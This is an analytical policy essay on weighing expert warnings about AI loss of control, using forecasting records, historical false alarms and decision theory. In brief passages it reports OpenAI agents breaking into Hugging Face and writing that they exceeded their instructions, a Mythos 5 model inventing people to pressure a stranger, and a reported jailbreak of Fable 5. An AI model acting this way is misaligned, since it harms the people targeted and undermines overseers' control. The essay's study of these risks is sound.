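This makes it hard to say how much weight to add for Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who wrote that AI could kill all humans. Reuters reported that he called Coxon's warning "correct". Hubinger still worked at the company Coxon had just left, so he had some reason to keep quiet if he disagreed or was unsure. But the two had probably heard many of the same arguments from the same colleagues, so their warnings are weaker evidence than warnings from two people who don't know each other.

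Experts who doubt the danger can also share a source for their views. Machine-learning researchers learn from similar textbooks and may take from them the assumption that a program is a tool. If a thousand people with that training say the danger is overstated, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached the same view independently.

The organisers of a hearing also affect how many experts appear on each side. For a private briefing to senators on 16 September, Bernie Sanders invited Hinton, Ajeya Cotra, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the schedule had no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. All three guests knew the subject, but any agreement among them would partly reflect Sanders's choice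 of guests. Before counting how many experts hold each view, an official could ask who chose the witnesses and who declined to appear.

### What each side stands to gain

Goldman illustrates the effect of money with research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. The company-funded researchers need not have lied, because financial interests can also affect which questions people ask and how they interpret unclear results.

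AI companies can benefit from both alarming and reassuring statements about AI. They want investors and customers to believe that their models are very powerful, and warnings of danger can help with that. They also want regulators to believe that the danger is under control. A legislator therefore can't simply discount whatever suits the company. Even support for regulation is ambiguous, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor.

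Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than its statements. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) proposed a way to test whether they meant it. He cited estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested reducing this to about 10%. If the companies were really slowing down, their progress towards automating that research would slow too, and outsiders could see it in the trends.

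The former employees have interests as well. Leaving a well-paid job is some evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Kokotajlo resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, whose work gets more attention if the danger seems close. Turner left over a Pentagon contract that he said had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He had sent Google's AI leadership 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and Google signed before its policy executives had finished evaluating them. His account is first-hand evidence of how Google makes decisions, but it gives much less support to his figure of one in three, which concerns a different question.

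Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain, so comparing the experts' interests seldom shows clearly which side to trust. Goldman thinks the hardest bias for a novice to spot is one that affects a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding. Both AI safety research and the much larger AI industry could have that bias.

### Forecasts that people can score

Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. In his example, ordinary people cannot tell in advance whether an astronomer has predicted the right day for a solar eclipse, but they can see for themselves when the day comes. Someone who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that others don't.

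A layperson can compare how well different groups have forecast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that someone who stretched the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have done well.

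The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that something like this would happen soon, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

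Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection can give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, had reached a verdict on five by August. Four were wrong, and all four predicted too much progress too soon. They included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts is a very small sample. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a raw success rate means little, since anyone can make easy predictions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. An official can compare forecasters only if they have answered the same questions.

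The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that an AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

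The same panel gave distant dates for a broader milestone, an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, experts expected it by 2050 and superforecasters by 2047. Strictly, the panel was predicting when most of its members would agree that such a system existed. This kind of wording is easy to misreport. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found such an error in its account of an earlier question, and the institute corrected it.

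Kokotajlo's group expects much faster progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group later compared its predictions with events, and few forecasters in this dispute have published such a detailed record of their own errors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%.

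Their recent forecasts have moved a good deal. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. At the end of September, Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

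This revision relied heavily on a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

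The group does well by Anderson's standard of responsible behaviour because it publishes its reasons and changes its mind when the evidence changes. But its forecast moved this far in three months and could move again. An official has good reason to plan for the possibility that AI companies automate their research in 2027, without treating that year as settled.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

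A good record of predicting AI capabilities shows that a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving, but not that they know what very capable systems would do, which is the main question in the dispute over misalignment. Kokotajlo, for example, could be right about how capable AI will be in 2027 and still be wrong about how dangerous it will be.

The two questions are still connected. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Fast progress weakens that reason for doubt but has no direct effect on others, such as the belief that developers will be able to correct their systems.

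The best-known estimates of catastrophe are a few years old. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Field. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4% among superforecasters and about 3% among AI specialists, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. Both exercises ended before the AI agents of 2026 existed, so the figures are useful as history but can't show what the same people would say now.

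An official won't learn much about which expert was right by waiting. Suppose a minister trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 33% while the other puts it at 0.4%. The first is therefore giving a 67% chance that the century ends safely, and the second 99.6%. If it does end safely, Bayes' rule implies that the minister's successors should favor the second forecaster by only about 60 to 40. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the first forecaster, but it would come too late to be of much use.

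Policymakers may want to average the estimates because nobody can score them. The usual way is to add the two figures and divide by two. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root. The two methods give very different results.

| How the official combines 0.4% and 33% | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16.7% |
| Geometric mean | 3.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 4.3% |
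| Arithmetic mean, with three experts at 33% and one at 0.4% | 24.9% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two forecasters has the right number and the official has no idea which. The geometric mean treats errors as multiples, so 3.6% is about nine times the lower figure and one-ninth of the higher. The official cannot decide by mathematics alone which mean suits this dispute, and the choice changes the answer more than fourfold. The problem of shared sources returns in the last row, where adding two more people who agree with the higher figure raises the average by eight percentage points.

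The 0.4% and 33% figures are estimates of different events. The tournament's 0.4% is for human extinction by 2100. The 33%, which is roughly Turner's estimate, is for an AI takeover, which some people might survive, and has no stated date. Coxon's "more likely than not" applies to the current path, so the chance could be lower if governments or companies change course. Before comparing such numbers, an official should ask each witness what event the number describes, by what date, and what the witness assumes people will do in the meantime.

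### Whether to use the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to support a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as engineers sometimes can, but no such theory exists for how advanced AI will behave. The third is personal judgement, which in their view becomes no more reliable when expressed as a percentage. Forecasters can show skill on ordinary questions by answering hundreds of them, but that record is little evidence of skill on very rare events, where even an error by a factor of a hundred may never be detected.

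They also worry about the political effects of these numbers. A figure such as 33% looks like a measurement, and a government might restrict people's freedom because of it. Citizens could reasonably ask for a justification that does not depend on one person's intuition.

The usual reply is that policymakers who refuse to estimate the chance of disaster still imply an estimate when they decide. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and prevent one in ten disasters that would each cost $1 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A council that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, and it might make a better decision if it said so and let others challenge the figure.

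This reply is correct, but the implied number is only a limit on the probability. It also depends on guesses about how well the rule would work and how bad the disaster would be, and a council member might vote no because of either. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept that every choice implies some probability while denying that the probability is evidence of anything. The reply shows that officials have to make a judgement, but not that an expert's percentage is a good basis for it.

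Dwyer's answer in New York was better than Menin acknowledged, though it was incomplete. If OpenAI would act the same way at 1%, 10% and 20%, the council did not need to know which figure was right. But all three are higher than the superforecasters' 0.4%, and Dwyer did not say what level would be acceptable. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. A company that claims to have made such a case is claiming that the chance of failure is low, so an official can fairly ask how low, and what evidence would change the company's mind.

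### What the two sides agree on

By Goldman's test, agreement between opponents is stronger evidence than agreement within one camp, because opponents are less likely to be copying each other. Opponents in this debate do agree on some points. In Field's survey, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people overstated those risks. Only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. LeCun and Kokotajlo both expect machines to match people in every domain eventually, but they disagree about when this will happen and which designs will get there. Neither defends how OpenAI contained its agents in July.

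The companies and their critics agree on some points too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that advanced AI needs regulation, and at the New York hearing their representatives were open to some of the council's proposals. Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation", though that phrase commits the company to very little. Kokotajlo asked the Senate for much more openness about what happens inside AI companies, and pointed out that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI. People who think the danger is small could support that request, since better records of what AI systems have done would help show that they are right.

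## What dismissal and overreaction have cost

An official dismisses a warning by rejecting it without examining its premises, and overreacts to one by responding in a way that is more burdensome or permanent than the evidence supports. Both definitions depend on what people could have known when they decided, so the outcome alone cannot prove either. A minister who studies a warning, rejects it for good reasons and turns out to be wrong made a mistake but did not dismiss the warning.

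A false alarm can also get a sensible response. In early 2025, astronomers calculated that 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across, might hit the Earth in December 2032. They responded by observing it more, which cost little and settled the question. According to The Space Review, the odds of an impact rose to 3.1% by 18 February and fell to practically nothing a few days later.

### The year 2000 problem

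When people prevent a disaster, the result can look like a false alarm. Programmers had long saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers might read 2000 as 1900. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs, and when the date came nothing important broke. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, judged that the spending was necessary. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), judged that most of the money spent worldwide was wasted.

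Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries and organisations that did little to prepare for the millennium bug. Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999, and its head later estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what it was. Italy had no serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made few repairs. Quiggin concludes that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever failed, except in a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

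The comparison with Italy is weaker than it looks. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* points out that the tiny sum quoted for Italy's spending covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies sent their repairs worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have relied on other countries' repairs too. That may be true of Australia, but not every country could have done the same, because somebody had to write the repairs.

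The evidence also changed while the money was being spent. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, to fail. By the end of 1999, according to the Senate committee, tests had put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of all failures would come during 1999, but Quiggin notes that no critical system failed that year. The spending of 1998 is therefore easier to defend than that of late 1999, since a reasonable response can become an overreaction if it isn't adjusted when the evidence changes.

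Officials had little reason to change course. Anyone who recommended full repairs could say that they had worked if nothing failed, while anyone who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for a failure. Governments made little effort afterwards to find out who had been right. Australia's 17-page official account did not compare costs and benefits. Looking back decades later in *Y2K*, Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

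A law to prevent loss of control of AI could leave the same uncertainty. If no catastrophe followed, supporters would credit the law and opponents would say there had never been a danger. Gartner's estimate was useful because it predicted what people would see in 1999 if the danger was real. Legislators could ask both sides in the AI dispute for similar predictions before voting.

### Asteroids and other ignored warnings

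Asteroid defence is the standard example of a danger that sounded like science fiction and was real. An asteroid or comet more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, or one chance in a thousand per century, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998). The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger in 1941, but hardly anyone took it up for decades. Lindley Johnson, the head of NASA's planetary defence programme, told *The Planetary Report*, "We got laughed at a lot." Astronomers called this the "giggle factor". Chapman, who took part in an early workshop on the subject, writes that one senior NASA official deliberately played the danger down.

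People who laughed at the asteroid threat could have checked its premises. By 1980, scientists had worked out how often large objects hit the Moon and the Earth by dating Moon rocks and counting the Moon's craters. In 1992, a NASA study that Congress had requested proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a telescope search for large asteroids that cross the Earth's path. David Morrison, who led the study, told Congress ten years later that the idea initially had very little support outside the committee he was addressing (SpaceRef, 2002).

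In 1998, the year of the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, NASA's asteroid search budget rose from $1.5 million to $3 million, according to Breaking Defense. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists a hearing on finding 90% of the large asteroids within a decade, held on 21 May, less than two weeks after *Deep Impact* opened. But the plan was already six years old, and in March a mistaken prediction that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 had made front pages around the world. The films probably sped up work that was already under way, much as *WarGames* did for computer security.

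By 2002 the survey had found more than half of the large asteroids. In 2022, planetary defence was getting about $150 million a year, according to Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi*. That year NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its path. Daniels (2022), in *Dinosaurs Did Not Have a Planetary Defense Program But NASA Does*, calls this the first intentional, controlled deflection of an asteroid.

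Laughing at the astronomers did little harm. Each decade of delay left people exposed to about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large impact that nobody was looking for, and none came. The case is also a poor guide to whether the warnings about AI are true, since people laugh at plenty of claims that deserve it. The astronomers won the argument because they could count craters and calculate orbits, and nobody has anything comparable for AI. But Congress began by spending a few million dollars to find out how large the danger from impacts was, and officials could do the same for AI without believing the warnings.

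Other ignored warnings did far more harm. The European Environment Agency has collected cases in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*, the second of which includes *Lessons from health hazards*. Asbestos is among the best-known cases. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last forms of asbestos until 1999.

An official can't use these volumes to estimate how often early warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which the warnings had been right. Ridicule was not the usual problem in those cases. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner describe agencies with reasons to keep quiet about a danger. Once an agency admits a danger exists, the public expects it to act, and the industry concerned may accuse it of creating hysteria.

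### "AI denialism"

After the Hugging Face break-in, a Platformer columnist complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that many educated people were refusing to think about it. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, had posted about OpenAI's agents on the social network Bluesky and collected the replies. Some people called the break-in a marketing stunt. Others said that there was nothing to worry about because a program has no intentions, or that this one had merely copied hacker stories and science fiction from its training data.

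The marketing argument is weak, because OpenAI did not notice for days that its own models were attacking another company. The other two replies may be true, but a company whose data an AI agent is stealing has the same problem whether or not the agent has intentions, and wherever it picked up the idea. All three replies fit the definition of dismissal, because none addresses whether such systems will do more harm as they improve.

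Refuting anonymous Bluesky users does not settle much, but the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport gave a better argument for staying calm. He pointed out that the purpose of the test was to break into things, and that such systems often ignore the suggested method of attack and find their own. In his view, OpenAI was sloppy and nothing "went rogue". Newport looked at how the system worked, so his argument is not dismissal. But he wrote before outside investigators had read the agents' records. They reported that hundreds of agents had organised themselves and had written that they were exceeding their instructions, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened.

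The alarmed can be dismissive too. "Denialism" is a convenient word for anyone who would rather not answer Newport.

### Nuclear power after 1979

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown at a Californian nuclear power station, opened on 16 March 1979. A scientist in the film says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days after the film opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. American utilities then stopped ordering new reactors for decades. Critics of precaution call this halt an overreaction that left the country dependent on fossil fuels. The coincidence makes it easy to blame the film.

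The decline began too early for the film or the accident to have caused it. Hansen and Tickner report that by September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. From 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11. Public opposition was only part of the explanation. Inflation had made borrowing for construction expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast.

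They could still have stopped the industry from recovering. The cost of nuclear electricity quadrupled in the 1980s, and stricter safety rules after the accident may have caused some of that increase, so fear and economics are not completely separate causes. Separating the film's effect from the accident's is even harder, because *The China Syndrome* came out only twelve days before the accident.

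Whether the halt was an overreaction depends on the risk as people understood it then. A 1975 study of reactor safety put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. In a country with 70 reactors, that means about one accident every four years at the high end and one every 350 years at the low end. A halt is much easier to defend at the high end. Critics are right that a full accounting would also have to include the harm from the coal that utilities burned instead.

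### Counting the false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out how often governments regulate a danger that isn't there. They compared 88 alleged cases with the scientific evidence. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had high confidence (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist. The list of cases in Hansen and Tickner breaks down as follows.

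| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk had to be traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false alarm | 4 | The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 |

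Hansen and Tickner's figures don't support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Four of the 88 cases, under 5%, were confirmed false alarms, but if every unsettled case turned out to be one too, the total would be 36, or 41%. Louis Anthony Cox also objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that their method labels many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating a disputed statistical link as a proven cause.

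Both sides have a sampling problem. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, so the review shows how often those critics were right rather than how often regulators were wrong. Hansen and Tickner say false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, but the European Environment Agency had picked its ignored warnings by hand, so nobody can compare the two rates.

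The review also measures only some kinds of overreaction. It leaves out all cases where the danger was real but the response was far too expensive, and it leaves out private panic. British parents who refused the MMR vaccine for fear of autism put children at risk of measles, but the review excludes this case because no government had restricted the vaccine.

Even a confirmed false alarm may not have been an overreaction. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918. President Gerald Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with a rare paralysing illness. By then they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The flu epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner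 still think it is far from obvious that Ford was wrong, given what scientists knew.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its chief thought distribution would take too long. He may have been right about that, but storing the vaccine would have let the government discard it if no epidemic came, instead of giving it to 40 million people, which could not be undone.

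### Hype and the wrong fixes

Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that alarm about AI can lead to a kind of overreaction for which she borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype". Criti-hype is criticism that accepts an industry's boasts, so that a warning about a product's danger also advertises its power. In her reading, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in described a failure of the company's controls as a feat by its models.

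Klonick worries that legislators who accept this account will write laws for a machine that is too powerful to contain, where the obvious remedy is a kill switch. She thinks the real problems were more ordinary: poor containment, no outside checks and no clear rule about who would pay for the damage. She wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits and security standards for internal tests, and to make companies liable for the harm they do to others.

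She also warns of path dependence, where an early choice becomes hard to change even after people see its faults. Her example is the cookie notices on many websites. Few people think the notices do much good, but replacing the rules behind them would take far more political effort than writing good rules at the start would have.

Her argument about hype has limits. A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and the investigators found that the agents had done more than use access that had been left open. Alarm has not crowded out her own proposals either, since by her description the House kill-switch bill would also make large AI companies report safety incidents. But her point about path dependence does not rely on any view of the models, and it applies to audits and liability rules as much as to kill switches.

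The words people use can also hide who is responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that AI companies benefit when the public sees their products as agents with minds of their own. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that the models in the British tests were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Seth's description overstates human control, since nobody had told Mythos 5 to invent people and pressure a stranger. An official can hold a company responsible for what its model did without claiming that someone ordered it.

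### The export controls of June 2026

US government action has already led a company to switch off its AI models once. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. The company now needed a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

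The government believed that somebody had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). Its letter gave no details, and fear of rebellion was not the stated reason. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained it. No court had settled whether a model's reply to a foreigner is an export at all, a question raised in a Harvard Law Review essay.

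Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days later, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had by then added more safeguards. Outsiders can't judge whether the order was an overreaction, because the government never showed its evidence. The order was at least short, and it was easy to both impose and lift because one official could do either by letter, without a hearing or a vote.

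Restrictions on dangerous abilities can also hinder defence. Platformer reports that the government made companies limit their models' hacking skills as a condition of release, which is why Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model in July.

Such measures also give power to whoever controls them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three kinds of AI risk worried them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5%, slightly ahead of AI's dangerous capabilities. A government that can withdraw a technology worldwide by secret letter has a great deal of power over it, and so would a few large companies if nobody else could afford to comply with the rules. A measure that reduces the risk of rebellion by concentrating control would therefore increase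 another risk that many experts consider serious.

Fear of a rival can also do damage. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had trained its models more and more aggressively in its race with Anthropic, despite a warning that this could end in a hacking incident. Even a mistaken fear can do harm. Suppose two companies would each spend six months on safety tests if they were sure the other would too. If each believes the other will skip the tests, both have a reason to skip them. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it continued its build-up. A senator who warns that China will build superintelligence first may lead companies to hurry, even if the senator meant to encourage care.

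### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics think that alarm about AI extinction makes people stop worrying about biased software or fake videos. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday for this reason. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial as dismissive of the larger risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various outcomes, for example on how likely each was and how much it would matter.

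The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In one experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and with that many, three or four will look significant by chance even if none is true. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the next, larger experiment.

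This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect ordinary people on the day they read them. People can worry about two harms at once, but a legislature also has to divide its time between them. A committee that spends a morning on Skynet has one morning less for biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An official could check this locally by counting the hearings and staff devoted to each kind of harm.

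### Which mistake is easier to undo

Hansen and Tickner suggest that people can catch overregulation quickly, while the harm from an ignored warning lasts. Their own cases only partly support this. People knew by the end of one winter that swine flu had not returned. But American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, for well over a decade after a safety scare in the late 1960s. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 until 2000.

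Swine flu and the year 2000 problem each had a date by which people would know what had happened, but a ban on advanced AI would not. Supporters would see each year without a disaster as success, while opponents would see it as proof that the ban was pointless. The ban would also prevent people from building the systems that could show who was right, and any company that did well under it would have a reason to defend it. So a permanent ban, such as the one in Bernie Sanders's bill, would probably be much harder to lift than Lutnick's order was, even if the danger turned out to be small.

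Dismissal is often reversible too. NASA started its search years later than it could have and lost only time. With AI, dismissal is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Loss of control would, by definition, be extremely difficult or impossible to reverse.

Even deeply entrenched laws can be repealed. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment and needed another amendment to undo the ban, but did so in under 14 years. Extinction would be permanent. This gives officials a reason to risk some overreaction to avoid dismissing a threat that could cause extinction, but how much they should risk depends partly on how likely that catastrophe is, which experts dispute.

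## Ways to decide when the probabilities are disputed

Officials often have to choose a policy without knowing how likely the danger is. Decision theorists have several rules for this, and which ones an official can use depends on how much is unknown. A casino faces risk, because it can calculate the odds on its roulette wheel. A company launching a new kind of product faces uncertainty, because it can list what might happen but has no reliable odds. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Some economists, including Dominitz and Manski (2025) in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use the term more broadly, for any case in which someone can list the possible states of the world but puts no probabilities on them.

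The dispute over loss of control fits both definitions. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% and one who puts it at 33% also disagree about how a very capable system would behave, so they have no shared model for calculating a better figure.

### Expected loss

Suppose a government can do nothing, adopt staged measures that tighten as AI systems become more capable, or ban the most capable systems. The danger will turn out to be either serious or slight. All the loss figures are invented.

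| Option | Loss if the danger is serious | Loss if the danger is slight |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Staged measures | 200 | 10 |
| Ban | 50 | 200 |

Theorists agree that the first step is to discard any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. A badly drafted ban with losses of 60 and 250 would be worse in both columns than the ban in the table, so nobody needs to consider it. None of the table's three options can be discarded this way, and Dominitz and Manski stress that no single rule is best for choosing among the options that remain.

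The most familiar rule is to minimise expected loss. The minister multiplies each loss by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the lowest total. If the minister puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100. The expected loss is 29 for staged measures and 185 for a ban, so the minister should choose staged measures.

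Many different estimates of the danger lead to the same choice. Staged measures are the best option if the danger's probability is between about 1.2% and 56%, so policymakers can adopt them even if one expert estimates 3% and another 33%. An expert who estimates 0.4% would do nothing, and one who estimates 60% would support a ban.

The main objection is that someone still has to supply a probability, and people also dispute the losses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe, make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost when a policy restricts AI. How bad extinction would be also depends on moral questions, such as whether to count people who would never be born.

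The size of the losses can matter as much as the probability. If every loss under serious danger were ten times as large, staged measures would be better than inaction when the probability of serious danger is above about 0.12%, and a ban would be better than staged measures above about 11%. Without changing their estimates, the expert who puts the probability at 0.4% would now support staged measures, and the expert who puts it at 33% would support a ban.

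### Rules that need no probabilities

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst loss is 1,000 for doing nothing and 200 for both staged measures and a ban, so maximin rules out doing nothing but doesn't settle the choice between the other two. If the ban's worst loss were 199, a minister following maximin would have to choose the ban, even if she were almost sure that the danger was slight and that staged measures would therefore lead to a loss of only 10. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use for climate policy, finds that maximin often leads to overly conservative choices for this sort of reason.

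*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two good reasons an official might still have to concentrate on the worst case. One is that the official cannot put precise probabilities on the scenarios and so decides as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that the official thinks worse outcomes deserve more attention, whatever their probabilities. Better evidence should make an official with the first reason less cautious, but it need not change the mind of an official with the second.

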